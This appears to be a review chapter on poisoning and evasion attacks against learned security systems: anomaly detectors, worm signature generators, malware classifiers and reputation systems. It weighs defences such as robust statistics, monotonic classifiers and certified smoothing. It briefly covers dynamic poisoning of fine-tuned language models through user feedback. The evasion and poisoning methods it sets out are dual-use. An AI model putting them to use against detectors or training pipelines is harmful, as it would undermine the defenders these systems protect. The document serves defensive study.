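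An attacker can spread the poisoning over several weeks. The monitor in this test retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding everything it had flagged. The attacker began with a little chaff and increased it by a fixed percentage each week, so that each retraining made the next increase look normal. Huang and colleagues call this boiling frog poisoning. Weekly increases of 5 or 15 percent substantially raised the number of missed floods within a few weeks. Increases of 1 or 2 percent took many weeks but were harder to notice.

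Like the attack on the centroid, this one works because the detector compares new data with a baseline that earlier poisoned data has already shifted. Discarding flagged data before retraining doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker adds so little chaff each week that most of it isn't flagged.

Rubinstein and colleagues' defense, ANTIDOTE, replaces ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. For example, changing the 12 to 60 in the readings 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 raises the standard deviation from about 1.2 to 15.8, but the median absolute deviation, a robust statistic equal to the middle value of the distances from the median, stays at 1. In the team's experiments, the robust detector withstood poisoning better than ordinary PCA and raised fewer false alarms when poisoned.

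The evidence for ANTIDOTE is experimental, whereas the centroid result gives an operator a number to check against an attack model. The general theory of robust statistics doesn't provide a guarantee for ANTIDOTE either. The median can withstand arbitrary changes to fewer than half of the readings, but an attacker who adds chaff all week changes every reading on the route. However, ANTIDOTE addresses an attacker whom the bound ν/(1 − ν) doesn't cover.

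Another defense cleans the data before the detector learns from it. Kloft and Laskov describe work by Gabriela Cretu and colleagues, who trained many small models on different parts of the traffic and discarded requests that some of them flagged as abnormal. In a later online version, earlier small models filter the data for the newest one. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows the small models can write requests that all of them accept, and so poison the next model.

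### Guarantees against an attacker who watches the learner

Bose and Lessard (2025) observe in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that research on certified defenses has mainly considered static attackers, who poison a dataset once, before training begins. A dynamic attacker watches the system learn and chooses each poisoned item in response. They are mainly concerned with language models and similar systems that developers fine-tune on feedback from users they can't fully trust, since those users could track how the model changes and adjust their feedback.

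The more traffic an attacker controls, the more they gain by following a centroid detector's boundary as it moves. If every poisoned request has to lie on the boundary of the original sphere, an attacker with a share ν of the traffic can cause an expected displacement that approaches ν radii. Following the moving boundary raises this limit to ν/(1 − ν). At 5 percent of the traffic, the limits are 0.050 and 0.053 radii, so following the boundary gains almost nothing. At 50 percent, they are 0.5 and 1. With all the traffic, the displacement can't exceed one radius if the attacker is held to the original boundary, but it has no limit if they follow the moving one.

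A guarantee for fixed datasets can also fail when a system chooses its own training data. The voting method described earlier assumes that an attack leaves the rest of the training set unchanged. If a detector learns only from requests it accepts, one poisoned request can move its boundary and change which honest requests it learns from later. Those changes also count against the number of insertions and removals the guarantee tolerates.

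Bose and Lessard present a framework for computing certified bounds on the effect of dynamic poisoning, and use the bounds to design learning algorithms that resist it. An operator can similarly use the centroid formula to choose a false positive limit. If the attacker supplies at most 10 percent of the traffic and needs to move the center by 0.179 radii for the exploit to work, the combined share μ has to stay below 15.2 percent. The operator can therefore set the false positive limit as high as about 5.7 percent and still keep the expected displacement below that distance.

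## Worm signature generators and proven limits on learning

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, usually by exploiting a flaw in software that accepts requests from a network. Many firewalls and intrusion detectors check traffic against signatures, which are rules that each recognize a particular attack. Because a worm can spread faster than a person can analyze it, researchers in the early 2000s began building programs that write signatures automatically. These signature generators learn from captured copies of the worm, so the worm's author writes part of the training data.

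### How Polygraph learned a signature

A polymorphic worm encrypts itself differently each time it spreads, so its copies look almost entirely different. Some bytes still have to stay the same, or the attack on the vulnerable program fails. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) used these fixed patterns to identify worms. The patterns may be only two or three bytes long, so Polygraph combined several of them in one signature.

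Polygraph learned from a pool of suspicious traffic, such as requests to addresses that no honest user has a reason to contact, and a pool of normal traffic. It looked for patterns common in the suspicious pool and rare in the normal one, and turned them into three types of signature. A conjunction signature blocks a request that contains all the patterns, regardless of order. A subsequence signature blocks a request only if they all appear in a fixed order. A Bayes signature scores the patterns in a request much as a naive Bayes filter scores the words in a message.

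A signature that is too narrow helps the worm's author because later copies get through. One that is too broad can also help, because an operator may withdraw it after finding that it blocks legitimate customers. Even a delay helps, since the worm keeps spreading while the generator learns.

### Decoys in correctly labelled traffic

The designers of Polygraph soon found ways to defeat it. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, studied a worm that carries decoys, which are patterns it doesn't need. If every captured copy contains the same decoys, a conjunction signature requires them too. The worm then leaves out one decoy and gets past the signature. When the generator captures a copy without that decoy, it issues a shorter signature, and the worm leaves out another. (Newsome and colleagues call this a red herring attack, a term Kloft and Laskov use for a flood of false alarms.)

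Newsome and colleagues estimated the damage with a model of a worm that picks addresses at random. The model has a million vulnerable machines, and the generator monitors 1,000 addresses. Between one captured copy and the next, the worm infects on average about a thousandth of the vulnerable machines it hasn't yet reached. Without decoys, the generator needs five copies, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5 percent. With 400 decoys, it needs 400 copies, and the worm infects 330,000 machines, or 33 percent. The model assumes that each new signature reaches every machine instantly, which favors the defender.

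A simpler worm includes each of its k decoys in a copy with probability p, and doesn't need to know when a new signature appears. About kpˢ decoys appear in all of the first s captured copies, and so in the signature, which then misses a share 1 − p^(kpˢ) of new copies. With 400 decoys, p = 0.995 and 100 captured copies, the signature contains about 242 decoys and misses 70 percent of new copies. With the best settings tested, this worm reached 305,000 machines in the infection model.

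The Bayes signature resists both attacks because the generator sets its threshold using normal traffic, so decoys that don't occur there can only raise a worm's score. But an attacker can choose decoys that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests. Those requests can then score higher than the worm. The operator must either block these requests or let every copy of the worm through, and capturing more copies doesn't help.

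Hamsa, a competing generator from 2006, had a proven limit on its false negatives. Newsome and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the worm copies already in the suspicious pool, not necessarily those the worm sends later. In experiments with random decoys, Hamsa missed 5 percent of new worm copies, while Polygraph missed 70 percent.

### Noise planted by the worm

In the basic decoy attacks, all the suspicious traffic comes from the worm. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, studied a worm that also sends harmless requests made to look suspicious. Each fake shares some patterns with one copy of the worm but lacks the bytes the exploit needs. Polygraph groups similar requests to separate worms from noise, but the fakes cause it to pair each worm copy with its own fake instead of with other copies. The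 fakes also contain patterns taken from ordinary web traffic, which distort the Bayes scores.

Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues built their own version from the published description. They ran the attack 45 times with one choice of ordinary patterns and 20 times with another. They counted a conjunction or subsequence signature as a failure if it didn't match the worm, and a Bayes signature as a failure if it could catch the worm only by blocking more than 1 percent of normal traffic.

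| Signatures that failed | First choice, one fake per worm copy | First choice, two fakes | Second choice, one fake | Second choice, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three in the same run | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

With one fake per copy, half the suspicious pool is noise. Perdisci and colleagues write that this much noise can defeat Polygraph most of the time. Their figures support this for most signature types individually, but Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in 56 percent of the runs with the first choice and 80 percent with the second. Two fakes per copy usually defeated all three types. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could withstand 80 percent noise, but they had tested it with ordinary traffic, not traffic designed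 to mislead it.

### A minimum number of mistakes for any generator

A better program might withstand these particular attacks, so Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) asked in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* how well any program that learns from such patterns could do.

In this model, the true signature consists of n patterns, and a request is malicious only if it contains all of them. For each true pattern, the attacker finds r − 1 decoys that the generator can't distinguish from it, so there are rⁿ possible signatures. The generator classifies requests one at a time. After each one, it learns the correct answer and updates its rule, which can be of any kind. The attacker knows the generator's algorithm and features, though not necessarily how the operator has tuned them, and can't falsify the answers.

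Venkataraman and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic generator (one that makes no random choices) to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. Suppose the worm needs two patterns. The first is either A or C, and the second is either B or D. The attacker sends a request containing A, B and D. Blocking it is a mistake if the first pattern is C, because the request is then harmless, and letting it through is a mistake if the first pattern is A. A second request, containing A, C and B, does the same for the second pattern. For one of the four possible signatures, the generator is wrong both times, even though every answer it receives is true. An attacker who can predict the generator's replies can work out in advance which signature that is.

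With more candidates, each request contains half of those still possible for one pattern and all the candidates for the others. A mistake rules out only half of the remaining candidates for that pattern, so the attacker can force log₂ r mistakes for each pattern. A learner that makes random choices still averages ½n log₂ r mistakes if every signature is equally likely, because any reply to such a request is wrong half the time.

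The minimum number of mistakes rises sharply if the operator refuses to accept one kind of error. For a worm with n = 5 patterns and r = 16 candidates for each, the general minimum is 20. A generator that must never block a harmless request has to let through anything it isn't certain is malicious, so the attacker can force n(r − 1) = 75 mistakes by sending worm copies that each lack one more decoy. If the generator must never miss the worm, it has to block every request that might be malicious, and the attacker can force rⁿ − 1 = 1,048,575 mistakes by sending harmless requests that each match one wrong signature.

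The attack on Polygraph's conjunction signatures resembles the first of these cases. Suppose the worm needs two patterns and has 200 decoys for each. A generator that allows no false positives can be made to miss 400 copies, whereas the general minimum is about 15 mistakes. Winnow, a learning algorithm from the 1980s, has a mistake limit of order n(log r + log n), which is close to the minimum. If a generator made 15 mistakes and all of them were missed worm copies, the worm in the earlier infection model would reach about 15,000 machines instead of 330,000. A better algorithm could therefore reduce infections substantially, even within the proven limit.

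In this model, the attacker can't force mistakes forever, because the true signature stays fixed and each mistake gives the generator information about it. Venkataraman and colleagues warn that if the attacker can change the true signature, the generator may never settle on the right one.

The minimum drops to zero if the attacker can't find convincing decoys, since r is then 1 and log₂ 1 is 0. It also falls if the generator only has to classify worms and the kinds of harmless request that regularly occur in normal traffic. For generators that add up weighted features, the proved minimum then becomes log r / log(1/d), where d is the largest share of the worm's patterns that occur together in such traffic. With 16 candidates per pattern, that is 4 mistakes if d is 0.5 and about 12 if d is 0.8. Signature generators are therefore most promising against worms that look little like normal traffic.

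### When two different rules produce the same data

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studies an attacker who, unlike the one in that model, can falsify labels. Each training example has a probability ν of coming from the attacker, who can choose both its content and its label, knows the rule the learner is trying to find, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that if ν is ε/(1 + ε) or more, no learner can guarantee finding a rule with an error rate below ε, except for some trivially simple sets of possible rules.

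Their proof constructs two situations that call for different rules but produce the same training data. In a simplified version with ε = 0.05, a spam filter receives 2,100 labelled messages. The attacker supplies 100 of them, a share of 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 percent. Of the 2,000 honest messages, 100 (5 percent) are invoices from an unfamiliar company.

- If the invoices are spam, honest users label 100 of them "spam", and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled "legitimate".
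- If the invoices are legitimate, honest users label 100 of them "legitimate", and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled "spam".

In both cases, the filter receives 1,900 other messages, 100 invoices labelled "spam" and 100 labelled "legitimate". No algorithm can tell the cases apart, so whichever way the filter classifies invoices, it misclassifies 5 percent of honest mail in one of them. For any ε, the attacker needs one false example for each honest example it contradicts, so ν = (1 − ν)ε, which gives ν = ε/(1 + ε).

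More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Just below the limit, learning is possible but slow. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, learning takes on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when the attacker's share is Δ below the limit. Here d measures the complexity of the set of possible rules. Halving Δ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

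A filter can do slightly better by making some decisions at random. If it tosses a coin for each invoice, it misclassifies 2.5 percent of honest mail on average in both cases. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a randomized algorithm that tolerates an attacker's share slightly above ε/(1 + ε). The exact limit therefore applies only to rules that always give the same answer for the same input.

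Kearns and Li also showed that, with a finite set of possible rules and enough examples, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples gives an error below ε if the attacker's share of the examples is below ε/4. For example, the error stays below 5 percent if the attacker's share is below 1.25 percent. Finding this rule may take an impractically long time.

The limit is much stricter for a learner that sees only one kind of example. To learn a conjunction of n yes-or-no features from positive examples alone, the attacker's share of the examples must be below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error. With 101 features and a target error of 5 percent, that is one example in 2,000. A signature generator that learned only from suspicious traffic would face a similar limit, which is a good reason to use normal traffic as well.

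Random labelling errors do far less damage than errors chosen by an attacker. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes random errors as benign noise, and Kearns and Li cite algorithms that can cope with them at any error rate below one half. An attacker does more harm with fewer false labels by concentrating them on the cases that decide between two rules.

### The centroid formula

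The critical share of traffic for the centroid detector, D/(1 + D), has the same form as ε/(1 + ε) because the attacker's share ν has to balance (1 − ν)D in one case and (1 − ν)ε in the other. However, D is the exploit's distance outside the boundary, measured in radii, while ε is the target error rate. Setting either to 0.05 gives a share of 4.8 percent, but a D of 0.05 doesn't mean that the centroid detector has a 5 percent error rate.

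The formulas also support different conclusions. Kloft and Laskov's result concerns one algorithm and one assumption about honest traffic, so a different detector might still withstand an attacker who exceeds the critical share. Kearns and Li's limit covers every algorithm, but only for the worst possible distribution of honest data. A particular filter may therefore fail at a share below the limit or, on some datasets, withstand a share above it. Steinhardt and colleagues certified their digit classifier against a larger share of poisoned images than this limit because they assumed particular clean data and an outlier check that the attacker couldn't influence. Those assumptions rule out the confusion that Kearns and Li rely on.

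### Changing what the attacker can do

If spammers supply 5 percent of a filter's labelled mail and can choose the labels, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent, for every distribution of honest mail. An operator who needs to guarantee an error rate of 1 percent has to change these conditions. Reducing the spammers' share to below 1 percent would remove this obstacle, but the known proof that such a guarantee is achievable requires a share below 0.25 percent.

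Reliable labels also avoid the problem Kearns and Li describe, because their argument depends on wrong labels, as Mahloujifar et al. (2018) point out. For worms, an operator can run a program under close monitoring and see whether a request takes control of it. This keeps harmless fakes out of the suspicious pool, but it slows servers considerably. Perdisci and colleagues also thought the methods then available were largely limited to attacks on applications rather than the operating system.

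Decoys can work even when every label is correct, so Newsome and colleagues recommended analyzing how each captured request takes over the program. The generator can then ignore bytes that play no part in the attack. In Venkataraman's model, this reduces the number of candidates, r, and therefore the number of mistakes an attacker can force. But the monitoring points then have to run the vulnerable software, which makes them harder to deploy than a device that only reads passing traffic.

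## Malware detectors whose score cannot be lowered by adding content

Newsome and colleagues wanted signature generators to ignore bytes that play no part in an attack. Irrelevant content is also a problem for antivirus programs that learn from examples to classify whole files. An attacker can add harmless content to a malicious program, and a detector that treats such content as evidence that a file is safe may let the program through, just as adding good words can get spam past a filter.

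A static malware detector classifies a file without running it, using features such as the library functions the program imports. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) lists file size, number of sections and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look) among the features that Windows Defender sends to its cloud service. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a closed environment and records what it does. This takes more time and equipment, and some malware does nothing harmful when it detects that it is being monitored.

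Adding content to malware is usually easier than removing it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that ready-made tools can add sections to a program, whereas removing an imported function requires the source code. Criminals who rent malware from its developers may not have that code. They also can't remove behavior that the attack depends on, such as ransomware reading and writing the victim's files.

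### The video game that fooled an antivirus product

In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a way to evade CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that classified programs with a neural network. According to SecurityWeek, the product seemed to give special treatment to files associated with a certain video game. When the researchers added strings of text from the game to malicious files, the product classified many of the files as harmless.

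CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US center that tracks software vulnerabilities, describes a bypass that reportedly worked on about 85 percent of the malicious files tested. In the vendor's own tests, it worked on 50 percent. CERT/CC considered the effort low because an attacker didn't have to rewrite the malware.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked the testing company SE Labs to try the original technique and others on the new version. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the product detected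 every altered file.

CERT/CC was less confident. It expected the patch to stop the known strings from working but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. SE Labs' result doesn't rule this out, since a different attack might still have worked.

### Scores that can only rise

A monotonic classifier rules out this kind of attack by design. Let x and x′ be the feature values of two files, and let f be the score for how malicious a file looks. The classifier is monotonic if:

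x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Here x ≤ x′ means that every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x. Suppose the detector flags files that score θ or more, and adding content never lowers a feature. If the detector flags the original file, the padded file has x′ ≥ x, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ θ, and the detector flags it too. The proof assumes that the attacker only adds content, but it holds for any amount.

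A linear classifier is monotonic if none of its weights is negative. Suppose a detector flags programs that score 3 or more, and adds 2 points if a program changes the list of software that starts with the computer and 1.5 if it records keystrokes. An ordinary classifier might also learn to subtract 3 points for text from a popular game, but a monotonic one has to give that text a weight of at least zero.

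| Program | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with both suspicious features | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The same malware with game text added | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A real game with both suspicious features | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The monotonic detector catches the disguised malware but also blocks the game. The two programs are identical on these three features, so no detector using only these features can tell them apart. To avoid blocking the game, a monotonic detector needs other evidence of malice or a higher threshold that lets more malware through.

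### The accuracy given up

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this drawback on 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They labelled a program malicious if at least four products flagged it. They assumed an attacker who knows the classifier completely and can make any number of changes to the malware, as long as each is easy and doesn't risk breaking it.

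They first decided which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. An attacker can import an extra function and never use it, but removing one the malware needs is harder, so they kept imports. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts, which an attacker can change in either direction. Other features had to be redefined to fit the rule:

- A signature from a trusted company is evidence of innocence, so the feature is 1 when that company has *not* signed the program. An attacker can strip a signature but presumably can't obtain one.
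- Packers are tools that hide a program's contents. Switching packers would change one feature from 1 to 0, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer at all.
- A count of opened files becomes a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. Some came from running the programs, so the detector wasn't purely static.

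Incer and colleagues trained classifiers on scans made before each of five dates and tested them on the next 40,000 scans. On average, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9 percent of malware with 1.0 percent false positives, while an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6 percent with 0.9 percent. The gap in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points depending on the date. Dropping features and the monotonic rule both contribute to this gap, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

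An operator can recover most of the loss by running both classifiers and blocking a program if either one flags it. One combination detected 73 percent of malware with a false positive rate of about 1 percent. The monotonic classifier caught 56 percent, and no permitted change can undo those detections. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17 percent, so an attacker could alter those programs to escape detection.

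The guarantee protects detections the classifier already makes, but doesn't help it recognize new malware. The monotonic classifier trained on scans from before March 2013 detected 57 percent of malware in the scans that followed. By June 2014 it detected 44 percent, and its false positive rate had risen from 1.0 to 4.6 percent.

### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft put the idea into a product within months. The company reported in 2019 that it had added its first monotonic models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018, and it cited the work of Incer and colleagues. It said it had three in use by 2019, one of which blocked malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. It did not give that model's false positive rate or estimate how often attackers still got through.

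Microsoft acknowledged that the monotonic models detected less malware overall than ordinary ones, and ran both kinds together. It presented the monotonic models as a defense against the video-game attack and against malware with a valid digital signature. Some attackers had impersonated registered businesses to obtain certificates for signing software, and Microsoft's monotonic models ignore such certificates. Incer and colleagues trusted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data. This rule would exclude a newly invented company, but not an attacker who had stolen a trusted signer's key.

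Defender combines its models' results with stacked ensembles, in which a further model learns how much weight to give each one. Adding harmless content can lower the score of any model that isn't monotonic, so the guarantee covers the final verdict only if the combining rule preserves it, as the "block if either flags it" rule does. Microsoft doesn't say in its account whether Defender's rule preserves the guarantee.

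Microsoft still appears to use these models. Its current documentation for Defender Antivirus lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among those that classify suspicious files in the cloud.

The same principle works for a detector that watches a program run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models in which each new line in the log of a program's actions can only raise the probability that it is malicious. A program can't offset suspicious actions with harmless ones, so the detector can stop it as soon as the probability passes the threshold.

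### Reducing the cost

Newer designs give up less accuracy. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studies Android malware detectors whose features are strings, such as the names of permissions an app requests. Most such detectors add up a contribution from each string, so harmless strings can cancel malicious ones. Making every contribution non-negative prevents this, but it makes large harmless apps look suspicious, because fifty harmless strings that each add 0.1 count as much as one strongly malicious string that adds 5.

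The MalSets detector turns each string into a list of 200 numbers, then keeps the largest value in each position across all strings. Fifty values of 0.1 in the same position therefore count as a single 0.1. An added string can raise a maximum but never lower it. As a result, only the last step, which combines the 200 maxima into a score, needs non-negative weights, and the part that interprets the strings can learn without that restriction. That part can also interpret strings that never appeared in training, which older detectors ignore.

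Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on 30 months of later apps. The attacker could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps to each malicious one. In the strongest of five attacks, the attacker knew the whole model and always chose the fragment that lowered the detector's score most. The F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect detector, reflects both false positives and false negatives.

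| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Detected malware that evades the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Neural network that adds contributions | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| MalSets and its ordinary version | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

Herzog and colleagues calculated the attacks from the recorded effects of each fragment on an app's features. No attack got any detected app past a monotonic detector. The proof implies this for attacks that only add features, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The monotonic rule cut MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, but MalSets did about as well as ordinary boosted trees that attackers could evade every time.

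Requiring non-negative weights in only part of a model can worsen detection without stopping attacks. When Herzog and colleagues applied this rule only to the last layer of the neural network that adds contributions, its F1 score fell to 17.5 and the strongest attack still succeeded every time. Added strings could still lower the values that earlier layers passed to the last one.

Monotonicity also limits a detector more when it uses too few features. A monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every harmless app that has all of the malicious app's features. This conflict affected 32 percent of malware when the detector used only 10,000 selected strings, but 3 percent when it used all of the strings.

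### Features that fall when content is added

The proof requires that adding content never lowers a feature, but many common features don't meet this requirement. If 30 of a program's 100 strings look suspicious, adding 200 harmless ones leaves the number of suspicious strings at 30 but cuts their share from 30 to 10 percent. A monotonic classifier that uses the share gives the padded file a lower score.

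Entropy has the same weakness when measured per byte. A section of 1,024 bytes in which all 256 possible values occur equally often, as they roughly do in encrypted data, has an entropy of 8 bits per byte, the maximum. If an attacker adds 1,024 zero bytes, the entropy falls to about 5 bits per byte. Total entropy, which is the per-byte entropy times the length, rises from 8,192 to about 10,200 bits, so an attacker can't lower it by adding content. Gimenez and colleagues included total entropy in a set of 40 features they chose because attackers can't easily reduce them.

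They compared these 40 features with EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, including the proportion of each byte value in a file. For each detector, they took 200 malicious Windows programs that it had caught and ran eight automated attacks on them, each for up to a minute. The table gives the share of programs that the detector still caught under every attack. Accuracy is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

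| Detector | Accuracy, 40 features | Withstood attack, 40 features | Accuracy, EMBER | Withstood attack, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With EMBER, the monotonic versions were less accurate and slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones. Operators who add the constraint to an existing detector without checking its features may therefore lose accuracy without getting the guarantee. With the 40 features, ordinary detectors withstood nearly all the attacks and were much more accurate than the monotonic ones, but only the monotonic ones had a proof that also covered untried attacks.

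Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse, that every robust detector is monotonic for some choice of features. The detector's verdict can itself serve as the only feature, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless". No permitted change can turn a robust detector's 1 into a 0, so that feature is monotonic. The theorem gives no method for finding useful features, but it means that designers who consider only monotonic detectors exclude no robust ones.

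### Removing, replacing and hiding features

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can remove a suspicious feature. Sometimes, though, the attacker only swaps one feature for another, as when a program replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to a close equivalent. This lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. A designer who knows about the swap can use the sum of the two counts, which stays the same. Incer and colleagues did something similar when they merged the functions a program imports at the start with those it loads while running.

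Gimenez and colleagues built ERDALT, a detector that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. On EMBER features it reached 93.0 percent accuracy and withstood 96.0 percent of the attacks. Its robustness is proved only if the training examples cover every way the attacker's changes can affect the features, and an operator can't normally know whether they do.

Packing is a larger problem for static detectors. It compresses or encrypts the original program, which can hide the imports and strings a detector counted as suspicious, so adding a packer can lower many feature values. Incer and colleagues relied partly on behavior in a test environment, which packing doesn't remove. But malware that detects the test environment can lower those features too, by not performing suspicious actions there. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their analysis, and regard defending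 against the removal of malicious features as an open problem.

Monotonicity also doesn't protect harmless programs. A vandal can get one blocked by adding suspicious content, which can only raise its score. Poisoned training data can still give a monotonic detector the wrong weights.

### Certificates from shortened copies

Another kind of guarantee covers removing content as well as adding it, but only for changes up to a certain size. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies that no change within a given edit distance can alter a detector's verdict. The edit distance between two files is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

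RS-Del is a form of randomised smoothing, described earlier, that uses deletions as the noise. It makes shortened copies of a file by deleting each byte with probability p. A base detector trained on such copies classifies each one, and these classifications count as votes on the verdict. An attacker can influence only some of the votes.

Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the shortened copy is the same as one from the original file. The share of copies classified as malicious can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If that share was μ, the file keeps its majority as long as:

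μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

Solving for r gives the certified number of edits:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋

Insertions and deletions need a more careful proof, based on the longest sequence of bytes the two files share, but the formula is the same for any mix of the three kinds of edit. If p is 0.995 and 98 percent of copies count as malicious, the certificate covers 130 edits. It covers 101 if 90 percent do, and 138, the maximum for this p, if all of them do.

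There are too many possible shortened copies to check them all, so RS-Del classifies a random sample, on the order of a thousand, and calculates a conservative lower bound on μ. The certificate then holds with a high probability that the operator chooses. RS-Del can also use different thresholds for the two verdicts, so an operator can give malicious files larger certificates than harmless ones.

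Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They reported a certified accuracy of 91 percent at 128 bytes, meaning that for 91 percent of test files the verdict was correct and no change of up to 128 bytes could alter it. With a majority vote, the formula allows a certificate of that size only if p, the probability of deleting each byte, is at least 0.9946, so each copy of a one-megabyte program contains about 5,400 bytes or fewer. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from deletion as minor, while Gimenez and colleagues call it significant.

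A later method from the same group adjusts the deletion rate to each input, because a fixed rate suits some input lengths better than others. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that this increased the median number of inputs covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A few more edits can account for a gain this large, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible inputs. For a sequence of 1,000 bytes, there are about 10³⁰ ways to replace six of them. The reported gains are for natural-language tasks, so they don't show that larger certificates are possible for malware.

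### How much attackers change

A 128-byte change is small for a program, with room for about ten function names the length of CreateFileEx. Windows programs normally store their sections in blocks of 512 bytes, so adding one section with content usually exceeds the 128-byte limit. Microsoft described the video-game attack as adding a large volume of strings, and packing can alter nearly the whole file.

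Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance is still a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort, because many published attacks make small changes one after another, and the distance grows with the number of steps. This fits an attacker who has to search for each change, but not one who already has a block of text that works and can add it all at once. Gimenez and colleagues object that the size of a change hardly matters to a malware author, because nobody looks at the bytes and the program only has to keep working. An attacker who alters images, by contrast, may have to keep a logo looking genuine.

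RS-Del can count edits in whole machine instructions instead of bytes, so changing several bytes of one instruction counts as a single edit. This fits attacks that rewrite a few instructions at a time. Huang and colleagues also found that RS-Del reduced the success rates of several published attacks. That result is evidence about those attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that RS-Del resists changes larger than the certificate covers.

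## Reputation scores and false identities

The guarantees against poisoning in the earlier sections all hold only if there is a limit on how much data the attacker supplies. Such a limit is hard to enforce in a reputation system, where the data are opinions and anyone who opens an account can supply them.

A reputation system turns records of past dealings into scores that help strangers decide whom or what to trust. Some systems average star ratings, and others give more weight to raters with good reputations. Recommender systems also look for people with similar tastes. Sellers gain from raising their own scores or lowering a rival's. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, note that a competing site may want users to stop trusting the recommendations altogether. They also collected early cases of manipulation. In 2001 Sony Pictures admitted that it had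 promoted films with quotes from invented critics, and some eBay users bought good feedback from other members. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, report that by 2007 people could pay to have articles rated highly on the website Digg.

Loiseau (2016) uses a simple game in *Network Economics* to show how a shared record of past behavior encourages honesty. Players meet in random pairs. Two honest players earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets an honest player, the cheat earns 2 and the honest player loses 1. Cheating an honest partner therefore brings an immediate gain of 1. If everyone can see the record and refuses to cooperate with known cheats, the cheat gives up 1 in every later round. Honesty is then at least as good as cheating for anyone who values each round at least half as much as the one before it. Without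 a shared record, only the victim retaliates, and in a large market the victim may never meet the cheat again.

A cheat can escape the record by returning under a new name, which Loiseau calls whitewashing. An entry fee can prevent this. A player who cheats every round, each time under a new name, earns 2 minus the fee per round, so a fee of 1 removes the advantage over honest play. But a site that wants new customers has good reason not to charge for accounts.

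### One party with many accounts

A sybil identity is one of several false accounts that a single party runs. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Each account may behave like an ordinary customer most of the time. A sybil attack works because the system counts one party's opinion many times. Researchers who study recommender systems also call this attack shilling.

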